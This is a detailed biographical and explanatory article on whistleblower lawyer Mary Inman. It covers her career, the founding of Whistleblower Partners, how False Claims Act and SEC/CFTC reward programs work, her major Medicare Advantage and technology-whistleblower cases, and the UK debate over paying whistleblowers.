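# Mary Inman: whistleblower lawyer, from Constantine Cannon to Whistleblower Partners

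## Mary Inman's career and the laws that pay whistleblowers

Mary Inman is an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, the people (usually insiders) who report wrongdoing by an organization. She has worked almost exclusively in this field since the late 1990s. Most of her cases fall under US reward programs, laws under which the government pays a whistleblower a share of the money it recovers because of the report. In March 2024, she and several colleagues left the law firm Constantine Cannon to found their own, Whistleblower Partners.

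People who work in AI may know Inman through two of her clients, Frances Haugen of Facebook and Tyler Shultz of the blood-testing company Theranos, or through Psst, a nonprofit for insiders at technology companies and AI labs. She sits on Psst's founding board. The legal directory Chambers ranks her in Band 1, its top tier, for whistleblower representation in the United States.

### Career

Inman comes from Houlton, Maine, according to the Bowdoin news item *Mary Inman ’90 Helps Export American Whistleblower Program to the UK*. She studied government and Russian at Bowdoin, graduating in 1990, and earned her law degree in 1994 at the University of Pennsylvania, where she was articles editor on the law review. She then clerked for two federal judges, D. Brock Hornby of the trial court in Maine and Norman H. Stahl of the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England.

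Inman spent a year as an associate at O'Melveny & Myers, a large commercial firm, in San Francisco. Then a headhunter offered her a place in the new San Francisco office of Phillips & Cohen, a small firm that specialized in whistleblowers. She had only a passing familiarity with the subject, she told The Glass Hammer for its April 2021 profile, *Mary Inman*. She stayed for about 17 years. By her account, only a handful of laws rewarded whistleblowers when she started. The work then was mostly suits under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the federal government.

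In March 2015 Constantine Cannon, a New York firm with a large antitrust practice, opened a San Francisco office with Eric Havian, who had founded Phillips & Cohen's office there. Inman and four other Phillips & Cohen lawyers joined him that July. Announcing the hires, Constantine Cannon (2015) credited her with 18 years of whistleblower work, which puts her start at about 1997, and with cases that had recovered more than $380 million for federal and state governments. That total doesn't separate out her contribution. By then she specialized in cases about overpayments to private Medicare insurers and fraud in public infrastructure projects. She said she moved because more False Claims Act cases were going to trial, and a firm that had won two of the biggest antitrust settlements in history had the money and staying power to fight large opponents.

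Two years later, in July 2017, she moved to London to start the firm's international whistleblower practice. Her biographies differ on how long she stayed. The career summary she supplied to Chambers gives three years, "between 2017 and 2020", as does the biography on her present firm's website, Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman*. RISE's conference biography, *Mary A Inman*, gives four. Three is the better figure because Inman supplied it herself, with dates. The extra year is probably the one that followed, when she divided her time between London and San Francisco. She was still doing so when The Glass Hammer profiled her. By December 2023, a conference program, International Bar Association's *Speaker details*, listed her only in the San Francisco office.

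### Whistleblower Partners

The new firm announced its launch on March 21, 2024, with offices in San Francisco, New York and Washington, D.C. Press reports differ on how many lawyers left Constantine Cannon. Sanders (2024), in *12 Ex-Constantine Cannon Attys Launch Whistleblower Firm*, reported twelve. TheLawyerMag, citing a Reuters story, reported ten, made up of nine partners and one associate, plus some part-time senior lawyers. Ten is the safer number for the full-time founders. The part-time lawyers probably explain the difference, although an early staff page, Whistleblower Partners' *Our Team*, lists three of them, which would bring the total to thirteen.

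The nine partners were Inman, Havian, Ari Yampolsky, Poppy Alexander, Chris McLamb, Hamsa Mahendranathan, Hallie Noecker, Michael Ronickher and Max Voldman, and the associate was Liz Soltan. Inman, Havian and Yampolsky had changed firms together once before, when they left Phillips & Cohen in 2015.

Ronickher gave Reuters a practical reason for leaving Constantine Cannon: a firm that does only whistleblower work has more freedom "to sue whoever needs to be sued." Lawyers generally may not sue their own firm's clients, so whistleblower lawyers at a full-service firm cannot easily take on the companies that hire it. Constantine Cannon's business clients included more than 60 merchants in a long fight with Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The breadth that had attracted Inman to the firm in 2015 therefore also limited whom she could sue. The parting seems to have been friendly, since the two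 firms went on working together on several cases.

In its opening statement, Whistleblower Partners (2024) described the typical whistleblower as a first-timer who learns the process alone and sometimes makes expensive mistakes. The firm promised to count a client as successful only if their life remained intact, whatever happened to the case. The statement is marketing copy, but it matches what Inman was saying three years earlier at her old firm. She told The Glass Hammer that her job went beyond legal advocacy, that "once you've blown the whistle, you can't unring that bell," and that she tried to make clients think through the effect on their families before they acted.

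Havian and Yampolsky explained two unusual features of the firm's business model in Daily Journal's *Whistleblower firm takes aim at Silicon Valley's defense ambitions* (2025). The firm works only on contingency, so it earns a fee only if the client wins, and cases often take years. It also shares its profits with everyone on the payroll, from administrative staff to senior partners. It has no non-equity partners, the lawyers at many large firms who hold the title without a stake in the business. Income under this model is irregular. Six months after opening, the firm secured a $79 million award from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), one of the largest that agency has made, and Yampolsky conceded that nobody could have predicted the timing.

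Contingency fees let people hire a lawyer they could never pay by the hour. But the firm earns nothing from a report that leads to no fine or recovery, however serious the danger it describes. Its income therefore depends heavily on what the reward laws cover.

### How a qui tam suit runs

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

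Section 3730 of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. The whistleblower files a complaint in federal court in the government's name, under seal, so neither the public nor the defendant can see it. The whistleblower also gives the government a copy of the complaint and a written account of substantially all their evidence. After the complaint is filed, only the government may bring another suit based on the same facts, so it is important to file first.

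The seal lasts at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government can ask the judge for more time if it has good cause. It often asks, according to *What is the False Claims Act?* by Phillips & Cohen, Inman's former firm, and large cases can stay under seal for years. During that time the whistleblower may still be working for the company and can tell almost nobody about the suit.

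The government then decides whether to join the case. If it joins, it takes over primary responsibility for running the case. The whistleblower remains a party, but the government can settle over their objection if the judge finds the terms fair, and it can have the suit dismissed once they have had the chance of a hearing. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds in a case the government joins, depending on how much they contributed. If the government declines, the whistleblower may continue without it, and the share rises to between 25 and 30 percent. In either case, a losing defendant also pays the whistleblower's reasonable legal fees.

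Suppose a contractor overcharges the army by $10 million. Triple damages come to $30 million, before penalties. If the government joins the case and wins the full amount, the whistleblower receives between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. If the government declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the range is $7.5 million to $9 million. The share is higher because the whistleblower's own lawyers must then finance the case, and a court can make the whistleblower pay the defendant's costs if it finds the suit clearly frivolous. Most successful cases settle, usually for less than triple damages, so the award is usually smaller.

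Several rules reduce or eliminate the whistleblower's share. If a suit rests mainly on information that is already public, such as a news report or a government audit, the whistleblower gets at most 10 percent, and the court may dismiss the suit unless the whistleblower is an original source of the information. A judge can reduce the share of someone who planned and started the fraud. A whistleblower convicted for their part in the fraud gets nothing.

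The same section protects workers against reprisals. If a company fires, demotes or harasses an employee for trying to stop a fraud on the government, the employee can sue within three years for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The protection covers contractors too.

Qui tam suits now bring in most of the money recovered under the Act. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of them in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of the year's record $6.8 billion total came from qui tam cases, and health care accounted for over $5.7 billion. Whistleblowers can go on alone when the government declines to join a case, and such cases accounted for $2.29 billion, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in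 2025* by TAF Coalition, a group that promotes qui tam suits. Not all of the record total has been collected. It includes large judgments still on appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

Defendants have meanwhile attacked the arrangement as unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed in a case called *Zafirov*, reasoning that a whistleblower who litigates for the United States acts as one of its officers, and the Constitution prescribes how officers are appointed. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, unanimously rejected that argument on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). It sent two related questions back to the Florida court, both about whether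 private suits take away power that belongs to the president. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, the Third and Fifth Circuits. Whistleblowers can therefore still file, but the law behind most of Inman's best-known cases is less settled than its age suggests.

### Tips to the SEC and CFTC

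The False Claims Act applies only when someone has cheated the government of money. A company that deceives its investors or a trader who rigs the price of a commodity usually has not done that. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created two more whistleblower programs for these cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities, runs one, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodities and derivatives, runs the other.

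Neither requires a lawsuit. The whistleblower sends a tip to the agency's whistleblower office, whose staff vet it and, if it is credible, pass it to the enforcement lawyers. The whistleblower can claim between 10 and 30 percent of what the agency collects, but only if the agency brings a case and orders the wrongdoer to pay more than $1 million.

If the same $30 million were an SEC penalty on a company that lied to its shareholders, and the company paid in full, the award would be between $3 million and $9 million. If the company went bankrupt after paying $5 million, the award would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, because the percentage applies to money collected. A penalty of $900,000 would produce no award.

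The two routes also differ in how well they protect the whistleblower's identity. A qui tam complaint normally becomes public when the seal lifts, with the whistleblower's name on it. Someone who tips the SEC or CFTC through a lawyer can stay anonymous even to the agency until just before it pays an award. For a person who hopes to keep working in the same industry, anonymity may matter more than a difference of a few percentage points in the award. Inman told The Glass Hammer that very few companies want to hire a known whistleblower.

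Whistleblowers who stay anonymous give up control of the case. The agency decides whether to investigate and what to charge, and if it does nothing, they cannot take over the case as they could under the False Claims Act. Inman puts more weight on getting somebody to act on the information, which she thinks is what whistleblowers want, and she considers an agency with a dedicated office and an obligation to pay more likely to do so. That is plausible, but it depends on how willing the agency's leaders are to enforce the law, which changes from one administration to the next. Her partner Yampolsky said in 2025 that the firm was watching for a reduction in enforcement.

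Inman also works under three other federal programs. The IRS pays 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects in larger cases, and the firm's $79 million award was almost exactly 30 percent of the $263.7 million recovered. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) takes tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and in April 2026 it proposed a program with awards of up to 30 percent. The Department of Transportation rewards people in the car industry who report safety defects, and the first person it paid was a client in South Korea represented by Inman's firm.

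## Her cases: Medicare fraud, Theranos and Facebook

Inman's largest cases concern Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run for the government. Her clients have accused insurers of making patients look sicker on paper than they were, because the government pays more for sicker patients. Of her four main cases of this kind, three ended in settlements. The fourth, against UnitedHealth, began in 2011 and still had no final decision in the spring of 2026. No court has found any of the four insurers liable.

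### How risk scores raise payments

Medicare pays a private insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most by avoiding sick people. Medicare therefore adjusts the payment by a risk score, a measure of how sick the member is. It calculates the score from diagnosis codes the insurer submits. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* sets out the main requirements for submitting a diagnosis. The record of a face-to-face visit must support the diagnosis, and for an outpatient visit, the condition must have required or affected the patient's care that day.

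Suppose, with invented numbers, that Medicare pays $1,000 a month for a patient with a score of 1.0. The insurer adds a code for heart failure, which raises the score to 1.3 and the payment to $1,300. If the patient has heart failure, the extra $300 goes toward care they will probably need. Otherwise, the insurer gains $3,600 a year for an illness the patient doesn't have. Across 10,000 such patients, the overpayment is $36 million a year, and triple damages under the False Claims Act would be $108 million.

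Medicare normally sees the codes but not the charts behind them, so it depends on audits to catch errors. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reported that audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. An audit shows only that codes were wrong, but a fraud case must also show that the insurer knew they were wrong, or at least ignored signs that they were. The evidence for that is usually inside the company.

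### Darren Sewell and Freedom Health

Darren Sewell, a doctor and executive at the Florida insurer Freedom Health, concluded that the company was cheating Medicare. He sued in 2009, when Inman was still at Phillips & Cohen. The government alleged that Freedom Health had submitted unsupported diagnosis codes from 2008 to 2013, and that it had misled Medicare about its network of doctors in order to expand into new areas.

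The company and its former chief operating officer settled in May 2017, after about eight years, with no determination of liability. The Justice Department put the total at $32.5 million, while Whistleblower Partners gives $32.7 million.

Sheelah Kolhatkar told Sewell's story in The New Yorker in early 2019, in *The Personal Toll of Whistle-Blowing*. Sewell's medical school, NEOMED (2019), retold it for its alumni, writing that he found the company taking hundreds of millions of dollars from the government, partly by "cherry-picking" profitable members and "lemon-dropping" costly ones. If he was right about the scale, the settlement recovered only a small part of the money.

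For more than a year, Sewell worked at the company while secretly helping the FBI investigate it. Constantine Cannon, Inman's firm at the time of the article, quoted Kolhatkar's remark that the False Claims Act had turned ordinary citizens into "a fleet of amateur federal agents," which was almost literally true of Sewell. He had to deal every day with colleagues he was helping to investigate, and because his suit was under seal, he could explain himself to almost no one. In 2014, three years before the case settled, he suffered a head injury. He has since died.

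The article presents Inman as a guide through this process as much as a litigator. Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman Featured in The New Yorker* mentions that her colleagues call her the "whistle-blower whisperer." Because the nickname comes from colleagues and is repeated by her own firm, it is weak evidence of how clients fare. Inman is more specific in her biography, where she says she is often the first person to tell whistleblowers that they have found a real problem and are being scapegoated for it. By then, many of them have spent years trying to get the company to change and have begun to doubt themselves.

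This kind of support can also help protect the case, though it cannot shorten it. A client who gives up halfway, or talks to a friend about the suit, can damage a case that still has years to run.

### Teresa Ross and Independent Health

Teresa Ross worked for Group Health Cooperative, a Seattle insurer. It hired a company called DxID to search old medical records for diagnoses it could still submit to Medicare. DxID belonged to another insurer, Independent Health of Buffalo, New York, and did the same work for its parent, in return for a share of the extra payments it generated.

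In 2012, Ross sued both insurers and DxID, alleging that many of the added diagnoses did not qualify. The government later made similar allegations against Independent Health and DxID. According to its complaint, DxID had asked doctors to sign forms adding diagnoses to a patient's record long after the visit. Group Health settled in 2020 for about $6.3 million.

Independent Health settled in December 2024, twelve years after Ross filed, again with no determination of liability. In the career summary she gave Chambers, Inman describes the settlement as "up to $100 million," a qualification that lists of large settlements often omit. Independent Health guaranteed $34.5 million, and DxID's former chief executive agreed to pay $2 million. The other $63.5 million is due only under certain conditions.

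### James Taylor and Kaiser Permanente

The Kaiser case is the largest of the four. James Taylor, a doctor, and Ronda Osinek, both former employees of the California health system Kaiser Permanente, each filed a suit. Inman represented Taylor. The Business Journal (2026) reported that the government's case consolidated allegations from six whistleblower complaints, so other whistleblowers and lawyers also contributed to the result.

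The government filed its own complaint in October 2021, covering 2009 to 2018. It alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent its doctors queries urging them to add these to the record of an earlier visit, often months and sometimes more than a year afterward. In many instances, according to the Department of Justice, the added diagnosis had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for individual doctors and clinics and linked bonuses to them. Its own doctors had objected and its compliance auditors had flagged the problem, which matters because the government has to show that a defendant acted knowingly.

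Kaiser settled on January 14, 2026, admitting nothing, more than twelve years after Osinek filed the earlier of the two suits. In a statement printed in the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026), the company described the matter as one of "historical Medicare Advantage documentation practices." Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* ranks it as the largest settlement yet over this kind of fraud, more than three times the $172 million the insurer Cigna paid in 2023. The government has not announced a corporate integrity agreement, which provides for a period of outside supervision and often accompanies a large health care settlement.

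Inman and her firm both put the Kaiser settlement at $581 million, but the Justice Department puts it at $556 million. The extra $25 million may be legal fees, which a defendant pays on top of a settlement, or it may cover claims the government did not take up. Without an explanation for the difference, $556 million is the figure to use. The whistleblowers received $95 million, or about 17 percent, near the bottom of the range for a case the government joins. The department named Osinek and Taylor but did not announce how they would divide the money.

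### Benjamin Poehling and UnitedHealth

Benjamin Poehling, a former UnitedHealth employee, sued the company in 2011. The suit stayed under seal for almost six years, until the government joined it in February 2017. More than $2 billion is at stake, and so far the case has gone badly for him.

The dispute is over how UnitedHealth used its own chart reviews. Doctors submitted diagnosis codes, and the company later had reviewers read the charts and list the codes they found. If the reviewers found extra diagnoses, UnitedHealth could submit them and collect more. The reviewers also did not list millions of codes that doctors had submitted and Medicare had already paid for. The government argues that UnitedHealth should have returned that money. Arnold & Porter's *End of an Era?* (2025) explains that this is a "reverse" false claim, in which the offense is keeping money owed to the government.

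UnitedHealth won some early rulings and lost others. In her October 2017 article *Allegations of Medicare Advantage Fraud*, Inman reported that *Swoben*, a related whistleblower suit against the company, seemed to be over, while Poehling's continued. The judge in Poehling's case had also refused to move it to Washington, where UnitedHealth was suing Medicare. In February 2018 he threw out some of the government's claims and let the rest proceed.

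The most damaging ruling came in March 2025 from Suzanne Segal, a former magistrate judge serving as special master, an outside expert the court appoints to handle part of a case and report to the judge. She recommended judgment for UnitedHealth on every remaining claim. The government had to prove that the medical records did not support the disputed codes, and she found a "complete failure of any evidence" on that point, the Star Tribune's *Whistleblower case against UnitedHealth shouldn’t proceed* reported. A reviewer may leave a code off a list for reasons other than a missing diagnosis. "A mere possibility of an overpayment is not enough," she wrote, as quoted in KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*.

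UnitedHealth says the ruling vindicates it after more than a decade of "wasteful and expensive" litigation. In April 2025 the Justice Department asked the judge to reject the report, which he is free to do. UnitedHealth Group (2026), its first-quarter report, listed that motion but no decision, and said the company could not estimate the outcome. If the judge adopts the recommendation and it survives appeal, Poehling will receive nothing, and neither will his lawyers, who work on contingency.

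Segal's reasoning does not easily apply to the Kaiser case, where the government alleged that the company had pressed doctors to change the records themselves. That reasoning is a serious problem for suits in which plaintiffs rely on an insurer's own chart reviews without rechecking the charts.

### Tyler Shultz, Frances Haugen and Mark MacGann

Inman has also used the False Claims Act outside health care, in cases against fashion retailers accused of cheating on customs duties (including the British firm Pure Collection) and over defective waterworks parts sold to towns in California and Nevada. These cases are much less famous than those of her three best-known technology clients, who mostly went to regulators and journalists.

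Tyler Shultz joined Theranos, which claimed to run many tests on a few drops of blood, in 2013. He came to believe that its machines were unreliable and that it was manipulating the checks meant to catch bad results. He wrote to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name, complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned in 2014. He then became a source for The Wall Street Journal, which exposed the company in October 2015. Theranos's lawyers pursued him over the leak, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. A lawyer other than Inman represented him in that dispute.

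Shultz's case also shows that the reward laws can offer little even to a famous whistleblower. The SEC's 2018 settlement with Holmes included a $500,000 penalty, which was too small on its own to produce an award.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Many concerned the company's research into harm from its products, including harm to teenagers on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents in September 2021, and Haugen testified to the US Senate that October. Of the three whistleblowers, she made the clearest public use of a reward program, filing complaints with the SEC arguing that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that its research contradicted. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, represented her in those filings.

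Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave The Guardian more than 124,000 company documents. Newspapers around the world used them in July 2022 to report on Uber's aggressive expansion and its private dealings with politicians. There is no public record that he claimed a reward.

Inman's role in these cases is hard to establish. Her firm's biography lists Haugen and Shultz as clients, and the summary she supplied to Chambers adds MacGann. Neither gives dates or describes what she did for them. She has spoken publicly about the Theranos case, including on a podcast in January 2025 and in a webinar in March 2026, but those came a decade after the events. It is fair to say that she has represented all three, but it would be a mistake to credit her with the disclosures that made them famous, particularly Haugen's.

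Part of the difficulty comes from the law. A False Claims Act suit eventually produces a docket number, a complaint and usually a press release, so an outsider can compare her firm's $581 million with the government's $556 million. There is almost no public record of a tip to the SEC or CFTC. Even when the agencies announce an award, they normally don't name the whistleblower, the company or the case. Both representative cases in Inman's firm biography are False Claims Act suits. An outsider can't tell whether she has won large awards from the SEC or CFTC, or none.

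### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Inman's verifiable cases all depend on a private person's right to sue on the government's behalf. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of Florida put that right in doubt with her 2024 ruling in *Zafirov*, a case close to Inman's own work. Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026) describes it as a suit by Clarissa Zafirov against medical providers for allegedly misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare.

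Mizelle's ruling followed a 2023 dissent in which Justice Clarence Thomas saw "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, as Crowell & Moring's *In the Upside Down* (2024) recounts. Inman told a trade publication that Mizelle's decision was "an aberration," but "that doesn't mean it isn't dangerous." Whistleblower Partners published her comment beside those of three partners, who were more confident. Max Voldman predicted that the appeals court would probably reverse, and said no court at any level had reached Mizelle's conclusion before. He was right about the appeal, but a Fifth Circuit panel had struck down part of the qui tam system in 1999, a decision the full court overruled in 2001.

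*Tick Tock* (Sievert, Harris and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle. An officer of the United States must hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. The court decided that whistleblowers do not hold a continuing position, because their role ends with the case, nobody can take it over from them, and they receive a single contingent payment instead of a salary. It therefore did not need to decide how much authority they exercise.

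The harder argument, that qui tam suits take power away from the president, is still unresolved in the Florida court, where the same judge has now ruled against qui tam suits twice. According to Sievert and colleagues, the defendants had until October 16 to ask for a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether they did either. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have joined Thomas in wanting the Court to consider the issue, and according to Dinsmore, Kavanaugh and Thomas repeated their doubts in 2025.

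The government's power to end these suits makes it harder to argue that whistleblowers have taken over the president's job. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had at first declined to join the suit, then stepped in to have it dismissed. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the claims "remain the Government's to control." But the same power makes whistleblowers' own cases less secure, and Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to seek more dismissals.

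The effect of a hostile ruling would depend on its scope. The 1999 panel objected only to suits that the government had declined to join. A similar ruling would not have affected Inman's four main Medicare cases, because the government backed them all. A ruling like Mizelle's would have barred her clients from filing them.

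## London and the argument over paying whistleblowers

Constantine Cannon sent Inman to London in July 2017 because British whistleblowers were already using American reward programs. Between 2011 and 2017 they sent the SEC 438 tips, more than people in any other country outside the United States, she said in an interview for LexisNexis' *New EU law will strengthen protection for whistleblowers* (2018). The firm wanted its London office to bring in more of these cases. In London, Inman also argued that Britain should pay whistleblowers itself, and she has continued to do so since she left.

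Inman's former employer, Phillips & Cohen, had already seen the opportunity and opened a London office, according to its *Whistleblower law firm opens London office* (2016). The New York Times headlined its story on Inman's move "Law Firm Sees Britain as Hunting Ground for U.S. Whistleblower Cases," which fairly describes the commercial motive.

US whistleblower programs can cover conduct abroad if it has a link to the United States, and the whistleblower need not be American or live there. The link required depends on the law. Under the False Claims Act, the US government must be the one cheated, as when a foreign company evades American customs duties. For the SEC, the usual link is that the company's shares trade in the United States. The SEC program can therefore cover a British bank that is listed in New York and hides losses from its investors, even if every meeting about hiding them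 took place in London. It generally does not cover a British bank that has no American listing or investors and cheats only its British customers.

### Pure Collection

Pure Collection, a knitwear retailer in Harrogate, England, made about half its sales in the United States. American customers owed no duty on a shipment worth less than $200, a limit the US later raised to $800. Above the limit, they paid a tariff of about 20 percent. The government alleged that the company split large orders into several parcels to stay under the limit (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maine, *British Luxury Knitwear Retailer and CEO Agree to Pay $908,100*, 2018). A $360 order would have incurred $72 in duty if sent in one box, but none if sent in two $180 boxes a few days apart with separate invoices. Avoiding duty saved the company money because it had promised to reimburse customers for any they paid.

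Andrew Patrick worked there from 2010 to 2014, first in the call center and then in packaging. He told US Customs about the practice in 2014 and the IRS in 2015 before hiring Inman's firm, according to Bangor Daily News' *Cashmere retailer settles lawsuit over ducking import fees* (2018). In May 2016 he sued in Maine, where the company had many customers. The government joined the case on July 14, 2017, the month Inman moved to London, so the case began before she practiced there. Phillips & Cohen's *UK whistleblower's case alleging US customs fraud by UK retailer settles* (2018) presents Patrick as a client of that firm as well.

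The company and its chief executive, Samantha Harrison, settled in February 2018 for $908,100 without admitting liability. The company's share was $875,538, of which $404,988 was restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The company therefore paid a little over twice the restitution amount. Triple damages on that amount would have been about $1.2 million, before penalties.

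Patrick's share was 18 percent, or $163,458. (Inman's figure of $162,000 is 18 percent of a rounded $900,000.) The company had three years to pay most of what it owed, and the government agreed to send him $36,000 at the start and about $3,500 a month after that, as long as the company kept paying.

The case is some evidence for Inman's argument that the legal procedure gets results. Two reports to US agencies had led to no public case, while a lawsuit that the government had to investigate led to a settlement in under two years. The case is weaker evidence for her argument that money brings people forward, since Patrick had gone to Customs two years before he sued.

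### Inman's case for rewards

Inman began her 2018 argument with the gaps in British law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers sue an employer that punishes them for reporting wrongdoing, but it does not make the employer investigate. She cited an estimate by veteran employment lawyers that only about 4 percent of these claims succeed. A worker who wins is compensated only for what one employer did, though the rest of the industry may never hire them again. *International Whistleblower Reward Programmes* (2023) gives the average tribunal award between 2015 and 2019 as £28,500. WhistleblowersUK, a British campaign group, worked on the report with Inman's team and that of Stephen Kohn, another American whistleblower lawyer.

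Whistleblowers therefore suffer for reporting while everyone else benefits. Inman said "insurance" would be a better word than "reward" for payments that correct this imbalance. When people told her that whistleblowers should report because it is right, she replied that they were ignoring how much whistleblowers sacrifice.

She also argued that paying whistleblowers produces evidence. Fraud is hidden, and the people who can see it have good reasons to keep quiet. In an EU survey she cited, 81 percent of Europeans said they had not reported corruption they had witnessed or experienced. If a share of the recovery persuades some witnesses to speak, the authorities get documents and testimony they might never have known to ask for. The wrongdoer funds the award, and the government keeps at least 70 percent of the recovery.

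Nick Ephgrave, then director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, made a similar case. Only 5 percent of his office's investigations came from whistleblowers, compared with 86 percent of one US agency's penalties in 2022, according to *Rewarding whistleblowers can't be done without wider reform*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank. Ephgrave attributed the difference to American rewards. The figures give his argument some support, but they aren't directly comparable because one is a share of investigations and the other a share of penalties. A few very large cases could account for much of the US figure.

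According to her biography at Whistleblower Partners, Inman has testified to the UK Parliament and the European Commission. The biography gives no dates for this testimony, but it lists a January 2021 talk to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Whistleblowing on whether rewards would work in Britain. That group is an informal gathering of members, so speaking to it is not the same as giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. In the 2018 interview, Inman welcomed the Commission's draft whistleblower directive for protecting contractors, volunteers and job applicants, but objected that it offered no rewards and no protection for Europeans who report to foreign authorities such as the SEC.

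By 2025 she was more optimistic about Britain. "The UK right now has a chance to leapfrog the US," she told the Financial Times in April, as quoted in Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman Featured in the Financial Times*.

One weakness of the insurance comparison is that insurance pays people who suffer a loss, while a reward pays only those whose information leads the government to collect money. Kohn told the Scottish news site The Ferret that 80 percent of reward claims produce no payment, and that the median award under the Dodd-Frank program is just over $1 million (Briggs, 2023, *"Bounty hunting" by US law firms in UK could exploit whistleblowing*). If one claim in five pays, an insider who expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by speaking up would need a $5 million award to break even on average. At a 20 percent share, the government would have to collect $25 million. Rewards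 can persuade people to report very large frauds, but they are poor insurance for anyone whose case is small or whose employer never pays a fine.

### The case against

Britain's financial regulators had rejected rewards for whistleblowers three years before Inman arrived. A parliamentary commission on banking had asked them to study the American system. In autumn 2013 officials from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) visited the SEC, the CFTC and the Justice Department, and met lawyers for whistleblowers and for companies. The FCA also placed a staff member at the SEC.

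The FCA and PRA's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) concluded that rewards would be unlikely to improve the number or quality of the reports the two regulators received. It said the American agencies had seen no significant increase in either and had paid no more than a handful of people since 2010. The programs were complex and costly to administer, and they gave nothing to most whistleblowers, who had told the regulators that they wanted better protection for everyone.

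The regulators also expected rewards to change how people behaved. Opportunists might pass on rumors and damage innocent people's reputations. A trader might draw others into an insider-dealing scheme in order to report them. If a case went to criminal court, the defense could argue that the main witness stood to gain from a conviction. And an employee hoping for a large award might go straight to the regulator, while banks were being told to build internal reporting systems that staff would trust.

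Their most durable objection was that a program paying a percentage of fines would pay almost none of the people who help British bank regulators, including some whose warnings prevented a loss. Most reports to the FCA and PRA led to closer supervision of a firm, and fewer than 1 percent led to a fine.

In 2024, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raised a different objection in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, published on Schneier on Security. They compared the SEC program to tax farming, the ancient Roman practice of licensing tax collection to private contractors, who squeezed taxpayers for short-term revenue because they had no stake in the long-term results. In their view, whistleblowers and their lawyers likewise pursue whatever pays. One law practice had collected about 20 percent of all SEC awards through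 2022. Companies could file tips to harm competitors, and ransomware gangs had already threatened to report their victims to the SEC. Schneier and Sanders expected AI to worsen these problems by letting firms produce tips cheaply and in bulk, and they wanted Congress to give the agency enough staff to find violations itself.

The comparison with tax farming is imperfect, because a tax farmer could demand money from people, while someone who tips the SEC can only send information and wait. The comparison fits the False Claims Act better, since a whistleblower can continue a suit that the government has declined to join. But the point about incentives holds for both kinds of whistleblower, and it applies to lawyers at least as much as to their clients.

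Inman gains from wider rewards because her firm earns a fee only when a client wins. Constantine Cannon, her firm until 2024, was listed as a supporter on the parliamentary group's website, and WhistleblowersUK ran the group's secretariat. Campaigners told Briggs that this was a conflict of interest. Eileen Chubb, of the charity Compassion in Care, feared that law firms would choose cases by likely profit and turn away socially important ones. Kohn replied that reward work is risky, that only a handful of American firms specialize in it, and that defending companies is more lucrative. Some defense firms have begun filing tips for industry insiders, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). These financial interests are a reason to prefer evidence from people who do not earn a share of the rewards, though they do not make Inman's argument wrong.

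### What the evidence shows

One of the 2014 findings is now out of date, since tips to the SEC rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 12,300 in 2022. The regulators had looked at the program when it was only three years old, which was too early to judge it. Nyreröd, in a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, criticizes their note for citing no research and making numerous inaccurate statements. He began his work as an assistant to an economist who wanted to rebut the note, but it is easy to confirm that the note has no references.

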